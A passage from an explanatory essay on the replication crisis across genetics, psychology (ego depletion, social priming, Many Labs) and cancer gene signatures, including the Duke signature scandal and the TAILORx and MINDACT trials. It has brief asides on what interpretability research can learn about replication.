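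Replication also became a normal condition of publication. Leading journals expected a team to confirm its main associations in a separate group of people, or to include enough groups that a fluke in one would stand out. After the 2019 study of depression, the researchers tested their 102 variants in another 1.3 million people, and 87 were significant again after correction for multiple comparisons. Border and colleagues made a similar check on a smaller scale, testing the 16 strongest results from the consortium's data in the UK Biobank. Three replicated, which was within the range of two to seven they had expected given a median power of only 14 per cent.

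The effects are so small that even a large sample can have low power. The strongest single association in the 2018 depression study had an odds ratio of 1.044. Detecting it with 80 per cent power takes about 34,100 people at the 0.05 significance threshold and around 170,000 at the genome-wide threshold. A study of 345 people, the median sample size in Duncan and Keller's review, would have about 6 per cent power at the 0.05 threshold, just above the 5 per cent false-positive rate.

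Many geneticists had expected common illnesses and traits to depend on a few variants with large effects, which a single laboratory could hope to find. They changed how they worked once they accepted that most of these illnesses and traits depend on thousands of variants with tiny effects, which gave rival groups a strong reason to share data.

It also changes the explanation of the earlier failures. If 10,000 of a million independent variants affect depression, the prior probability that a randomly chosen variant does so is 1 in 100, not 1 in 100,000. That would make the candidate-gene hypotheses less far-fetched than they look, but at 6 per cent power only about 1 per cent of the significant results would have been true. Even those would have badly exaggerated the size of the effects, as small brain-imaging studies did with correlations.

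Drug companies now use genetic evidence to choose which proteins to target. In 2024 Eric Minikel and colleagues estimated that drugs with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to get from clinical trials to approval as drugs without it. Their figure includes evidence from rare inherited diseases, where the responsible gene is usually much clearer, so the advantage doesn't come from genome-wide studies alone.

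### Ancestry, family and mechanism

An association can replicate and still be misleading about causes. Suppose a geneticist looks for variants that affect how often people in San Francisco eat with chopsticks. Any variant more common in people of East Asian descent will be associated with chopstick use, and the association will replicate in another sample from the same city. Researchers reduce this confounding by adjusting for ancestry, which they estimate from the rest of the genome, but small differences can remain and add up across thousands of variants.

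Families cause a similar problem. Parents pass on their genes and also provide the home, so a variant that makes parents more likely to read to their children may appear to improve the children's school results directly. Comparing siblings largely avoids this, because each sibling inherits one version or the other at random. When Laurence Howe and colleagues made such comparisons in 2022, the associations with educational attainment shrank by roughly half, while those with height changed much less.

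Researchers are again arguing about measurement. They often identify depression from a short questionnaire, or a single question about having seen a doctor, so that they can recruit hundreds of thousands of people. Na Cai and colleagues showed in 2020 that genetic associations found this way are less specific to depression than those found with fuller diagnostic criteria. This partly justifies Moffitt and Caspi's worry about large, cheap studies, but it doesn't support their claim about 5-HTTLPR.

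A polygenic score predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many of a person's variants. Scores for depression account for only a few per cent of the differences in liability, too little to predict much about an individual. They also work less well in populations that the original studies neglected. In 2019 Alicia Martin and colleagues found that scores developed mostly in Europeans were, on average over 17 traits, about 4.5 times less accurate in people of African ancestry. The variants measured on a genotyping array often only lie near the ones that affect the trait, and which variants tend to occur together differs between populations.

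Working out what an associated variant does takes much longer than finding it. Most associated variants lie outside the parts of genes that encode proteins, and the nearest gene may not be the relevant one. In 2007 researchers linked obesity to variants inside a gene called FTO, and many assumed that FTO was responsible. By 2015 laboratory experiments had pointed to two other genes, IRX3 and IRX5, which lie much further along the chromosome. This took eight years even though the association was one of the strongest in the genome. Researchers have now found almost 700 associations with depression, each with a far smaller effect than the FTO variants, and have yet to turn any of them into a new antidepressant.

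## Which psychology programmes failed to replicate?

Psychologists had to repeat old experiments one by one to find out how many of their published findings were true. They had no finite list of candidates to test all at once, as geneticists had with the genome. In *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, the Open Science Collaboration (2015) repeated 100 studies from the 2008 issues of three leading journals. Its 270 researchers usually chose the last experiment in an article. They asked the original authors for materials and comments on the plan, and registered each plan publicly before running the study.

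Of the 97 studies that had originally reported an effect, 35 (36 per cent) gave a significant result in the same direction when repeated. If every effect were real and as large as first reported, about 89 should have done so. Significance is a crude criterion, since a replication with a p-value of 0.06 counts as a failure, so the Collaboration also used others. The replication teams judged 39 of the 100 attempts successful. In 47 per cent of cases, the original effect lay within the replication's 95 per cent confidence interval. When the old and new data were pooled, 68 per cent of effects were significant, but this test is lenient because the pooled data include any exaggeration in the original result. The average effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.40 in the original studies to 0.20 in the replications.

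Half of the effects in cognitive psychology replicated, compared with a quarter in social psychology. Findings with stronger original evidence replicated more often. Of those with an original p-value below 0.001, 63 per cent replicated, compared with only 2 of the 11 with a p-value above 0.04. The expertise of the original and replication teams made little difference.

### Were the replications at fault?

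Gilbert, King and colleagues (2016) argued in *Comment on “Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science”* that many of the replications were poor copies of the original studies. One original study asked Israelis to imagine the consequences of military service, while its replication asked Americans to imagine those of a honeymoon. To estimate how often imperfect copies disagree, they used data from Many Labs, an earlier project in which 36 groups of participants took the same set of tests. Only 65.5 per cent of the results from one group fell within the confidence interval of another. At that rate, about 34 of the 100 replications should have failed even if every original finding was true.

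They also found that replications succeeded 59.7 per cent of the time when the original authors had endorsed the plans, and 15.4 per cent of the time otherwise.

Members of the Collaboration replied in the same issue of *Science* with *Response to Comment on “Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science”* (Anderson, Bahník et al., 2016). They pointed out that the original authors had recommended or endorsed three of the six mismatches on Gilbert's list, and that a fourth study had replicated successfully. Their best argument was that when two results in Many Labs disagreed, the second was larger about half the time, as one would expect from random differences between laboratories, whereas 83 per cent of the effects in the Collaboration's project shrank. Random error can't explain that shrinkage, but one would expect it if journals had mostly published the studies in which luck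 made an effect look bigger.

Authors might also have withheld their endorsement because they doubted their own findings, and 18 had not responded. Lakens (2016), a methodologist, thought the confidence-interval measure had been a mistake from the start, because there is no reliable benchmark to compare it with. Anderson and colleagues conceded that the data allowed both optimistic and pessimistic conclusions and did not yet justify either. In *A Response to the Reply to Our Technical Comment*, Gilbert's team welcomed this as an admission that there were no grounds for pessimism.

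*Many Labs 5* (Ebersole, Mathur and colleagues, 2020) tested whether poor design had caused some replications to fail. The team took ten studies whose original authors had objected to the replication plan in advance, revised the plans and sent them to experts for review. Several laboratories then ran each study under both the disputed plan and the revised one. The median correlation was 0.04 with the disputed plans and 0.05 with the revised ones, compared with 0.37 in the original studies, so better design did little to restore the effects. Poor copying may still explain some failures among the other 90 studies, but these ten were the most likely to show it.

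### Low priors or flexible analysis?

If the replications were mostly sound, something was wrong with the original findings. Pollanen can account for the low replication rate even if every researcher was honest. With a prior of 0.10 and power of 0.35, 44 per cent of significant findings are true. If replications detect 75 per cent of true effects, and 5 per cent of false ones by chance, the expected replication rate is 0.44 × 0.75 + 0.56 × 0.05, or about 36 per cent.

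The match depends on the assumed power of 75 per cent. The Collaboration put the average power of its replications at 92 per cent, which would raise the expected rate to 43 per cent. Pollanen's lower figure is defensible, because the Collaboration calculated power from the original effect sizes, which were probably too large. But nobody knows the true figure, and flexible analysis could also explain the observed rate. If a quarter of the hypotheses were true, power was 0.50, and flexible analysis had raised the false-positive rate to 0.20, the expected replication rate would be 37 per cent. The observed rate is therefore consistent with a field that tests unlikely ideas honestly or one that tests more plausible ideas carelessly.

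*Estimating statistical power, posterior probability and publication bias of psychological research* reports that over 90 per cent of published psychology studies have had positive findings for five decades. With Pollanen's prior and power, honest research would produce significant results in only 8 per cent of studies. Psychologists would then have had to leave about 99 per cent of their negative results unpublished, which is hard to believe. It seems more likely that many results became significant through choices researchers made while running or analysing their studies.

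In 2011 Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn showed how easily this can happen. They simulated experiments with no real effect in which a researcher could measure two outcomes and report the better one, add participants if the result was not yet significant, adjust for gender, or drop one of three experimental conditions. Each of these ordinary choices alone raised the false-positive rate from 5 per cent to between 8 and 13 per cent. Together they raised it to 61 per cent. With a prior of 0.10, fewer than one in six significant findings would then be true, even if the studies detected every real effect.

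They also ran a real experiment and used the same freedom to show that listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" made students about a year and a half younger. The result was significant (p = 0.04) after they adjusted for the age of each student's father. They chose this absurd conclusion deliberately. In the same year Daryl Bem, a respected social psychologist, published in earnest nine experiments that appeared to show that people can sense future events. *International initiatives to enhance awareness and uptake of open research in psychology* lists his article among the events that started psychology's reforms. Anyone confident that precognition does not exist can treat Bem's experiments as a null model, like the dead salmon, that shows how much evidence psychology's normal methods could produce when there was nothing to find.

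### Ego depletion

The Collaboration tried to replicate most findings only once, so its results are weak evidence about any particular programme. Psychologists tested ego depletion much more thoroughly. In this theory, self-control draws on a limited resource, so using it on one task leaves less for the next. In a 1998 experiment by Roy Baumeister and colleagues, hungry students sat in front of fresh chocolate biscuits and radishes. Those who were allowed only radishes later gave up on an unsolvable puzzle after about 8 minutes, while those who had eaten the biscuits lasted about 19.

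In 2010 Martin Hagger and colleagues pooled 198 tests of the theory and found an average difference between groups of 0.62 standard deviations (d = 0.62), which is fairly large for psychology. Evan Carter and Michael McCullough reanalysed the same tests in 2014 and noticed that smaller studies had reported larger effects, as happens when small studies are published only if they find something. They fitted a line relating each study's effect to its imprecision, then used it to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find. One version of this correction gave an effect indistinguishable from zero. Such corrections can go too far, especially when the true effect varies between studies, so the reanalysis was a good reason to run new experiments but did not refute the theory.

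Hagger then led a test in 23 laboratories with 2,141 participants, published in 2016. People in the depletion group had to follow a tricky rule about when to respond to the letter "e" in words on a screen. Everyone then did a second task that required concentration. The effect was d = 0.04, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15. Baumeister and his longtime collaborator Kathleen Vohs objected that the first task was a poor test. In the original version, participants got into the habit of crossing out every "e", then had to override that habit under a new rule. The computer version skipped the habit-forming step, so it may have required little self-control.

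This was a reasonable objection, and Vohs and her colleagues tested it by letting 36 laboratories choose between two procedures that specialists in ego depletion considered suitable. The main analysis, published in 2021, included 3,531 participants and found d = 0.06. The data were about four times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. Including people whom the plan had excluded gave a significant effect of 0.08. Also in 2021, Junhua Dang and colleagues used different tasks in 12 laboratories and found a small but significant effect of 0.10.

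The large tests therefore allow for a real effect between zero and 0.10. A study would need about 1,570 people in each group to have 80 per cent power to detect an effect of 0.10, but only about 40 to detect one of 0.62. Nearly all the earlier studies were far too small to detect such a small effect, so their significant results provided almost no evidence about it.

Ego depletion has failed adequate tests of its central effect, but some researchers still defend it. In a 2024 review, Baumeister and three co-authors said that its replicability was now well established and recommended longer, stronger tasks to make sure that people were tired. But few people doubt that hours of hard mental work are tiring. The theory attracted attention because it claimed that a few minutes of resisting biscuits would weaken performance on an unrelated puzzle, and a study of prolonged fatigue doesn't test that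 claim.

### Social priming

Social priming is the idea that a passing cue can change how people behave without their noticing. In the best-known experiment, published in 1996, John Bargh and colleagues asked 30 students to make sentences from jumbled words. For half the students, some of the words were associated with old age, such as "Florida" and "wrinkle". These students then took about a second longer than the others to walk down a corridor just under ten metres long. The team repeated the experiment with another 30 students and got almost the same result.

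Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2012 with 120 people, timing them with infrared sensors instead of a stopwatch. The words made no difference to walking speed. In a second experiment, they told some experimenters to expect primed participants to walk slowly and told others to expect the opposite. Participants slowed down only when the experimenter expected them to. The experimenters may have given some unintended signal, so participants in the original study could really have walked more slowly, but not because of the words.

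Kahneman told readers of his 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* that disbelief in priming results was "not an option". In September 2012 he warned priming researchers, "I see a train wreck looming", and suggested that a group of laboratories replicate one another's findings. In 2017, after other psychologists published a critical analysis of the studies in his chapter on priming, he admitted that he had placed too much faith in underpowered studies. He acknowledged the irony that his first paper with Tversky had been about researchers' misplaced trust in small samples.

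Social priming effects have fared poorly in large replication studies. *Investigating variation in replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) reports the first Many Labs project, which had 6,344 participants and failed to replicate the two social priming effects it tested. One original study had found that Americans gave more conservative answers to political questions after estimating the time of day in four photographs if two of the photographs contained an American flag. In the other effect, a glimpse of money was supposed to make people more supportive of the existing social system.

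In 2018, 23 laboratories tested the claim that people score higher on a trivia quiz after thinking about professors than after thinking about football hooligans. The original difference was 13 percentage points, but among the 4,493 participants in the replication it was 0.14. Some social priming effects may still exist, since nobody has tested all of them this way, but the famous demonstrations have failed to replicate and the programme has lost most of its support.

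Semantic priming is a separate phenomenon with a similar name, and it replicates very well. People recognise the word "nurse" a few hundredths of a second faster if they have just read "doctor". Psychologists have found this repeatedly since 1971. Each participant sees many pairs of words, which averages out much of the noise, and the response comes almost immediately after the cue. Bargh and others partly relied on semantic priming to make social priming plausible, but faster recognition of a related word is weak evidence that words can change how someone walks several minutes later.

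### How weak programmes survived

By 2012 ego depletion and social priming each had a large literature of apparently successful studies. Many of these were conceptual replications, which test the same idea with a different procedure. For example, a researcher testing whether thinking about old age makes people slow might measure reaction times instead of walking speed. Such studies can show that an effect is general, but only if researchers also count the ones that fail.

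In 2012, Harold Pashler and Christine Harris explained why conceptual replications, which test a finding with a different procedure, are risky. If one succeeds, the researcher publishes it as further support. If it fails, the researcher can blame the new procedure and has little reason to publish the result or doubt the original finding. Suppose 20 laboratories test variations on an effect that does not exist. One should succeed by chance at the usual significance threshold, and 12 should succeed if all of them analyse their data as flexibly as Simmons's imaginary researcher. Readers would then see 12 studies with different methods supporting the same conclusion. A direct replication repeats the original procedure, so a failure can't be blamed on a change in method, but psychologists rarely published one.

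The theories were also loose enough to accommodate many results. In *Induction is not optional (if you’re using inferential statistics)*, the psychologist Tal Yarkoni uses the walking experiment as an example. Slow walking supports a theory of social priming only if several other assumptions hold, such as that the experimenter did not influence the participants and that the two sets of words had no other relevant difference. A defender of the theory can blame a failed prediction on one of these assumptions. Even a successful prediction provides little support for the theory, because "group A will score higher than group B" is so vague that many other theories could have predicted it too.

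Ego depletion researchers changed their account of the limited resource. In 2007 some proposed that it was blood glucose, and reported that a sugary drink restored self-control. Other researchers then found that rinsing the mouth with the drink and spitting it out seemed to work too, although almost no sugar could have reached the blood. The theory's defenders later said that people conserve energy before it runs out. Another group reported in 2010 that depletion affected only people who believed willpower was limited. Each finding led to more studies and a more elaborate theory, while the basic effect remained in doubt. Imre Lakatos, the philosopher Yarkoni quotes, considered this kind of patching a sign of a degenerating programme.

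After 2015, defenders of psychology often appealed to "hidden moderators", unknown differences in people or settings that decide whether an effect appears. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Reproducibility Project* notes that editorials and a statement from the American Psychological Association were quick to raise this possibility. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and O'Donnell, 2018) tested it by repeating 28 findings, each in about half of 125 groups of people from 36 countries and territories. If hidden moderators were common, an effect should have been strong in some places and absent in others, but the results depended more on which effect was being studied than on where or on whom it was tested. Effects that failed overall generally failed everywhere. A moderator could still have been missing from every site, but then the original claim was much narrower than its authors had said.

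Most follow-up work in interpretability is also conceptual replication. A team that reports a similar feature or circuit in a new model, using a new method, has not repeated the first study. Readers also rarely learn how many other teams looked and found nothing. Direct replication is much easier than in psychology, because anyone with the same model weights and code can run the same analysis on the same model.

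### Effects that replicated

Ten of the 13 effects in the first Many Labs project replicated consistently. One was anchoring. If people first see a figure that is clearly too high or too low, such as a wrong distance from San Francisco to New York, their estimates move towards it. Another was the framing effect that Tversky and Kahneman reported in 1981. People choose a safe option more often when it "will save 200 people" out of 600 than when "400 people will die", even though the outcomes are identical. An effect of question wording that an American researcher reported in 1941 also replicated. In the 1941 study, 62 per cent of people would not "allow" speeches against democracy, but only 46 per cent would "forbid" them.

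In all these cases, participants could plainly see the information meant to influence them, and it concerned the question they were about to answer. In the failed priming studies, researchers expected an incidental cue to change something only distantly related to it. Many of the surviving effects are also large and easy to state without a theory, which left little room to reinterpret a failure. The comparison is not completely fair, because Klein and colleagues chose simple designs that worked online and included some effects they already knew to be reliable. But it agrees with the Collaboration's finding that surprising results replicated less often.

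The choice of effects also explains why success rates vary so much between projects. Ebersole and colleagues collected the rates in the table, each based on that project's main criterion for a successful replication.

| Project | Findings that replicated |
|---|---|
| Many Labs 1 (2014) | 10 of 13 (77%) |
| Open Science Collaboration (2015) | 36 of 97 (37%) |
| Laboratory experiments in economics (2016) | 11 of 18 (61%) |
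| Many Labs 3 (2016) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Experimental philosophy (2018) | 29 of 37 (78%) |
| Social science in *Nature* and *Science* (2018) | 13 of 21 (62%) |
| Many Labs 2 (2018) | 14 of 28 (50%) |

Ebersole and colleagues count one more success for the Collaboration than the original report did. They also apply a stricter significance threshold to *Many Labs 2*, which had 15 successes at the usual 0.05 threshold. None of the projects sampled randomly from all of psychology, so averaging their rates would not give the share of psychology findings that are true. Even effects that replicate tend to be smaller than first reported. In the *Nature* and *Science* project, the successful replications found effects about three-quarters as large as the originals on average.

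Newer projects have tested replication in other subjects. *Estimating the Replicability of Sports and Exercise Science Research* (2025), the first large replication project in that field, found that only 28 per cent of studies replicated. A much larger project called SCORE repeated tests of 274 effects from psychology, economics, education, political science, sociology and business, and judged success by 13 methods. *Evaluation of replication success* (van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás, 2026) calculated how well those methods work for studies of the sizes SCORE used. It found that none could reliably show whether a replication had succeeded, because one original study and one replication often contain too little information. The conclusion about ego depletion, which dozens of laboratories have tested, is therefore much more certain than the conclusions about most of the Collaboration's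 100 studies.

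## What went wrong with gene signatures for cancer?

Two statisticians, Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, exposed a serious failure in cancer research by reanalysing data that were mostly already public. The failure involved expression signatures, sets of genes whose activity is supposed to predict how a patient's cancer will develop or which drug will work. A gene is "expressed" when a cell uses it to make a protein or another product. In the late 1990s researchers began to use microarrays, small chips that measure the expression of thousands of genes in one sample. In *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines*, Baggerly and Coombes (2009) use ovarian cancer to show why signatures were appealing. Only about 70 per cent of patients respond to the standard first treatment, so a test that identified in advance those who will respond would be very useful.

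### More genes than patients

The Institute of Medicine's *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012) notes that gene-signature studies often measure many more variables than they have samples. This makes it easy for a model to overfit, or learn accidental features of the data used to build it, so that it fits those data well but new data badly.

Suppose a researcher takes 12,558 gene measurements from each of 15 samples, nine resistant to a drug and six sensitive to it. Suppose also that none of the genes has anything to do with the drug. There are 5,005 ways to pick six samples out of 15, so each gene has a 2 in 5,005 chance of separating the groups perfectly, with the sensitive samples either all above or all below the resistant ones. About five genes will do so by chance. Combining genes makes perfect separation even easier, because a weighted sum of 14 genes, with a suitable cut-off, can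 split 15 samples into any two groups.

Cross-validation should reveal this, but it fails if the researcher used all the samples to choose the genes, because the chosen genes then fit the test samples too. Machine-learning researchers call this data leakage, and it is closely related to the circular analysis that inflated correlations in brain imaging. In 2003 Richard Simon and colleagues simulated 20 patients with 6,000 meaningless gene measurements each. When they chose the genes first and cross-validated afterwards, the model classified every patient correctly in about 90 per cent of the simulated datasets. When they chose the genes again in each round, without using the patient held out for testing, the model did no better than guessing.

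*Gene selection and classification of microarray data using random forest* describes the correct procedure. The researcher divides the samples into ten parts, sets one aside, ranks the genes using the other nine, predicts the outcomes in the tenth, and repeats this for every part. The problem was well known by 2006, but *A comparison of univariate and multivariate gene selection techniques* still cited nine publications that had made the mistake. *Very Important Pool (VIP) genes* describes a milder version of the mistake, in which researchers build several candidate gene sets from the training samples, then use the test samples to pick the best one.

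Fitting a signature to one group of patients can hugely exaggerate how well it predicts outcomes. *A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer* reports a computer search for the signatures that best fitted one group of patients. Some had a hazard ratio above 20, meaning that bad outcomes occurred at more than 20 times the rate in one half of the group as in the other. The same signatures were useless in other groups of patients.

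### The Duke signatures

In late 2006 Anil Potti, Joseph Nevins and colleagues at Duke University announced a way to match patients with chemotherapy drugs. They used a standard panel of 60 cancer cell lines, which are tumour cells that laboratories keep growing. For each drug they picked the most sensitive and most resistant cell lines, found the genes whose expression differed most between the two groups, and used those genes to build a model to classify patients. They reported success with seven drugs. A later study estimated that using the Duke predictions might have raised the response rate among some breast cancer patients from 44 to 70 per cent. By August 2009, 212 papers had cited the original paper.

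Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes worked at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, where several groups wanted to use the method. According to the National Academies, Baggerly and Coombes first approached Potti and Nevins with questions on 8 November 2006. They published their objections a year later, and Potti and Nevins replied that the approach was "reproducible and robust". The Duke papers didn't describe the analysis fully, so the pair worked out what the Duke team had done by trying to regenerate its published figures.

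The genes listed for the drug cisplatin did not separate sensitive from resistant cell lines. When Baggerly and Coombes replaced each gene with the one in the next row of the data table, the new list separated them clearly, so somebody had shifted the original list by one row. The shift explained 41 of the 45 entries. The other four were DNA-repair genes, which the Duke team had singled out as evidence that the signature made biological sense. The team's own software did not select any of these four, and two were not even on the microarrays that supplied the data.

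For doxorubicin, the Duke team tested its signature on 122 samples from leukaemia patients and labelled 23 sensitive and 99 resistant. The study that collected the samples reported 94 sensitive and 28 resistant, which suggested that the team's labels were reversed. Reversed labels would lead doctors using an otherwise accurate signature to give the drug to the patients it would not help. Only 84 of the 122 samples were distinct, and one appeared four times, labelled sensitive once and resistant three times. The team published corrections, but its new list of 95 samples still contained 15 duplicates, six of them with contradictory labels.

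Baggerly and Coombes found that labels had been reversed at least once for every drug they could check in more than one source. A figure in a paper on temozolomide was the earlier figure for cisplatin. Cyclophosphamide has no direct effect on cell lines, because the body must first convert it to an active form. Yet its signature had reportedly scored 0.943 at predicting patients' responses, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Baggerly and Coombes's closest reconstruction scored 0.348. When they applied the Duke method without the errors, its predictions were no better than chance.

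### Trials, retractions and a misconduct finding

By then Duke was using the signatures to choose treatments for patients in clinical trials. In a lung cancer trial, the choice between cisplatin and pemetrexed depended on a signature, and Baggerly and Coombes had found that the pemetrexed labels were reversed. Some patients could get the wrong drug if the method worked, and doctors would learn very little from the trial if it didn't.

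Duke suspended three trials in October 2009 and asked outside statisticians to review the method, but did not show them a further critique that Baggerly and Coombes sent during the review. The statisticians approved the method, and the trials restarted early in 2010. In July 2010 *The Cancer Letter*, a trade newsletter, reported that Potti had falsely claimed to have been a Rhodes scholar. Duke suspended the trials again and closed them that November, when Potti resigned. *Nature Medicine* retracted the original paper in January 2011, and other journals retracted later ones. In 2015 the US Office of Research Integrity found that Potti had committed research misconduct. One of his grant applications said that 6 of 33 patients had responded to a drug, when only 4 had enrolled and none had responded. He settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

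Overfitting, careless data handling and misconduct are separate problems, though one project can have all three. An honest researcher with well-organised data can still overfit, and testing the model on new samples will show it. A shifted row can spoil the results of a sound method, and another researcher can find the error by rerunning the analysis if the data and code are available. Proving misconduct usually requires the original records. In 2009 Baggerly and Coombes described only simple errors, and they acknowledged that researchers may make such errors in good faith. It remains unclear how much overfitting contributed to the Duke signatures. The corrected method may have failed because of overfitting, or because cell lines are too different from tumours in patients.

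Poor documentation was common well beyond Duke. Baggerly and Coombes cite a survey of 18 papers in *Nature Genetics*, which required authors to deposit their raw data. The results of ten of those papers could not be reproduced even in principle.

The US National Cancer Institute asked the Institute of Medicine to recommend ways to prevent another such case. The institute's 2012 report advised researchers to finalize every step of the computation before testing a signature on independent samples, and to make their data and code available. It also advised journal editors to do more to resolve alleged errors. The committee's chair, Gilbert Omenn, said in a statement reprinted in the Research Advocacy Network's *IOM Report* that a clearly defined process could have prevented the problems at Duke. He was probably right, because a blind test of a finalized signature on new patients would have shown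 that it failed, whether the cause was noise, a shifted row or invented data.

### Random genes predict survival too

Many other signatures did predict outcomes in new patients, but researchers often drew the wrong conclusion from this. A typical study found a set of genes that marked a biological process in cells or mice, such as a response to low oxygen. If those genes also predicted survival in breast cancer patients, the researchers concluded that the process helped drive the disease in people.

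Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011), in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, tested this reasoning on data from 295 Dutch patients. They started with three signatures that had no apparent connection with cancer: one from the blood of people who had laughed after a meal, one from the brains of mice that had lost fights, and one from skin cells from different parts of the body. All three predicted survival. They then generated 1,890 sets of random genes, matched in size to signatures in a large public database. At the usual 0.05 threshold, 77 per cent of these sets predicted survival, as did over 90 per cent of random sets with more than 100 genes.

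They also compared 47 published breast cancer signatures with random gene sets of the same size. About 60 per cent of the signatures did not predict patient outcomes significantly better than the random sets, and 11 did worse than the median random set.

Random sets of genes can predict survival in breast cancer because proliferation, the rate at which a tumour's cells divide, predicts survival and affects the expression of many genes. Venet and colleagues measured proliferation with 131 genes whose expression in healthy tissue rises and falls with that of PCNA, a standard marker of dividing cells. In the tumours, 58 per cent of the genes on the microarray correlated with this measure. A random set of 100 genes will therefore include dozens that carry some information about proliferation. Combining them tends to cancel out their individual noise, so larger random sets predict better.

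When Venet and colleagues adjusted the data for proliferation, the signatures lost most of their ability to predict survival. To check that the adjustment had not just damaged the data, they repeated it with the proliferation values shuffled among patients, and it made no difference to the predictions. Some researchers had tried to avoid the problem by removing known cell-division genes from their signatures, but this doesn't work because so many other genes carry the same information.

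*A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature* objects that the three unrelated signatures had fairly low hazard ratios, between 1.8 and 2.4, and that a real signature should come with an advance prediction of whether high expression is good or bad. The second objection is reasonable, but halving the 77 per cent would still leave far more successes than expected by chance. The paper also argues that a random signature that works in one group of patients will fail in others. This is true of signatures that fit noise, but these random signatures pick up proliferation, which also matters in other groups of breast cancer patients. In a second group, about half of the signatures in the public database predicted survival, and the 47 published signatures ranked in almost the same order. *Significant random signatures reveals new biomarker for breast cancer* later generated 48,000 random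 signatures from the Dutch data and supported the original result.

Random signatures predict outcomes much less often in some other cancers. *A multi-gene signature predicts outcome in patients with pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma* describes a test of over five million random signatures. Only 1,138 predicted outcomes in all of the first three patient groups, and none of those did so in a fourth after correction for multiple comparisons. Researchers therefore need to compare signatures with random ones separately for each disease.

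Random gene sets are a different null model from the randomised networks used in interpretability. Venet and colleagues kept the patients' data intact and randomised the choice of genes, whereas randomising a network's weights destroys what the network has learned. A proposed circuit could easily beat a randomised network and still explain a behaviour no better than an equally large random set of components from the trained network. Both controls are needed because useful information may be spread widely through a trained network, as information about proliferation is spread through a tumour's genes. The control that tested SAEs with frozen random directions left the trained network intact.

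### Two tests that lasted

Venet and colleagues stressed that their results have no bearing on whether a signature is useful to doctors. Two breast cancer signatures have proved useful for deciding whether a woman who has had surgery for early breast cancer needs chemotherapy as well as hormone-blocking drugs.

The developers of the 21-gene test, sold as Oncotype DX, started with 250 candidate genes and data from 447 patients. They chose 16 cancer-related genes and five reference genes, and fixed a formula that turns the expression of these genes into a score from 0 to 100 before testing it on stored tumours from 668 other patients. The 70-gene test, sold as MammaPrint, had a less promising start because its developers chose the genes from about 25,000 using only 78 patients. Some of those patients were also among the 295 in the first large follow-up study. But the developers kept the signature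 fixed afterwards, so others could test it properly.

*Adjuvant Chemotherapy Guided by a 21-Gene Expression Assay in Breast Cancer* (Sparano, Gray and colleagues, 2018) reports the TAILORx trial, which enrolled 10,273 women with hormone-sensitive breast cancer that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Women who scored up to 10 on the assay received hormone therapy alone, and women who scored 26 or more also received chemotherapy. The 6,711 women in between were randomly assigned to hormone therapy alone or with chemotherapy. After nine years, 93.9 per cent of those assigned to hormone therapy alone were alive, compared with 93.8 per cent of those assigned to both. The rate of recurrence, new cancer or death was 1.08 times as high without chemotherapy, with a confidence interval from 0.94 to 1.24. The researchers had decided in advance that a ratio of 1.32 would be unacceptable. Almost a fifth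 of the women assigned to chemotherapy didn't have it, but an analysis by actual treatment gave a similar result.

MINDACT, a European trial of the 70-gene test, enrolled 6,693 women. Its main question was about women at high risk by standard clinical criteria but low risk by the gene test. *70-gene signature as an aid for treatment decisions in early breast cancer* (Piccart, van 't Veer and colleagues, 2021) reports that 95.1 per cent of these women who had no chemotherapy were alive and free of distant spread after five years. The lower bound of the confidence interval was 93.1 per cent, above the 92 per cent minimum the researchers had set beforehand.

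Doctors still disagree about younger women. The table gives the percentage of women free of distant spread after nine years in TAILORx and eight in MINDACT. MINDACT also counted deaths from any cause, and its figures are for women with hormone-sensitive cancer, high clinical risk and low genetic risk.

| Trial and group | Without chemotherapy | With chemotherapy |
|---|---|---|
| TAILORx, all ages, score 11–25 | 94.5 | 95.0 |
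| TAILORx, 50 or younger, score 11–15 | 97.2 | 98.0 |
| TAILORx, 50 or younger, score 16–20 | 93.6 | 95.2 |
| TAILORx, 50 or younger, score 21–25 | 86.9 | 93.4 |
| MINDACT, over 50 | 90.0 | 90.2 |
| MINDACT, 50 or younger | 88.6 | 93.6 |

Both age analyses were exploratory, and in MINDACT the confidence interval for the younger women's benefit just included zero. Still, two trials of different tests found the same pattern, which makes a fluke less likely. Chemotherapy may help younger women partly by shutting down their ovaries, in which case drugs that do this directly might work equally well, but neither trial can settle this. TAILORx also can't show that women with high scores benefit from chemotherapy, because it assigned all of them to chemotherapy. The evidence for that benefit comes from tumours stored in older trials.

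The two tests lasted because their developers fixed the formulas in advance, and the formulas were then tested on other patients, treated later. Nobody could adjust a formula to suit the new results, so luck during development could not improve them. The Duke signatures were never fixed for long enough to be tested this way. The team used a different formula to combine the drug predictions for each of three drug combinations, and Baggerly and Coombes could not tell which formula a published "validation" was meant to validate.

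The surviving signatures worked in patients but did not explain cancer. The 21-gene and 70-gene tests share only one gene, and the 21-gene formula gives the most weight to proliferation, which doctors had used for decades to judge breast tumours.

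## What happened when others repeated preclinical experiments?

Baggerly and Coombes could show that the Duke signatures were flawed without running any experiments, because the errors were in data they could download. For most laboratory findings about cancer, the only real check is to repeat the experiment. Preclinical research is work on cells and animals before anyone tries a treatment on patients. A researcher might switch off a gene in tumour cells to see whether they stop dividing, or give a compound to mice with implanted tumours to see whether the tumours shrink.

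Drug companies search this literature for proteins worth targeting. Developing a drug can cost hundreds of millions of euros, so many companies first repeat the key experiments in their own laboratories. They do this to avoid wasting money, and correcting the literature is at most a by-product.

### Bayer and Amgen

In 2011 three scientists at Bayer surveyed the company's laboratory heads about 67 early projects, 47 of them in cancer research. The published data fully agreed with Bayer's own in only 20 to 25 per cent of the projects. In almost two-thirds, discrepancies delayed the project or, more often, ended it. Findings held up no better when they came from prestigious journals or when several independent groups had published them. Results failed even when Bayer's scientists copied the published method exactly.

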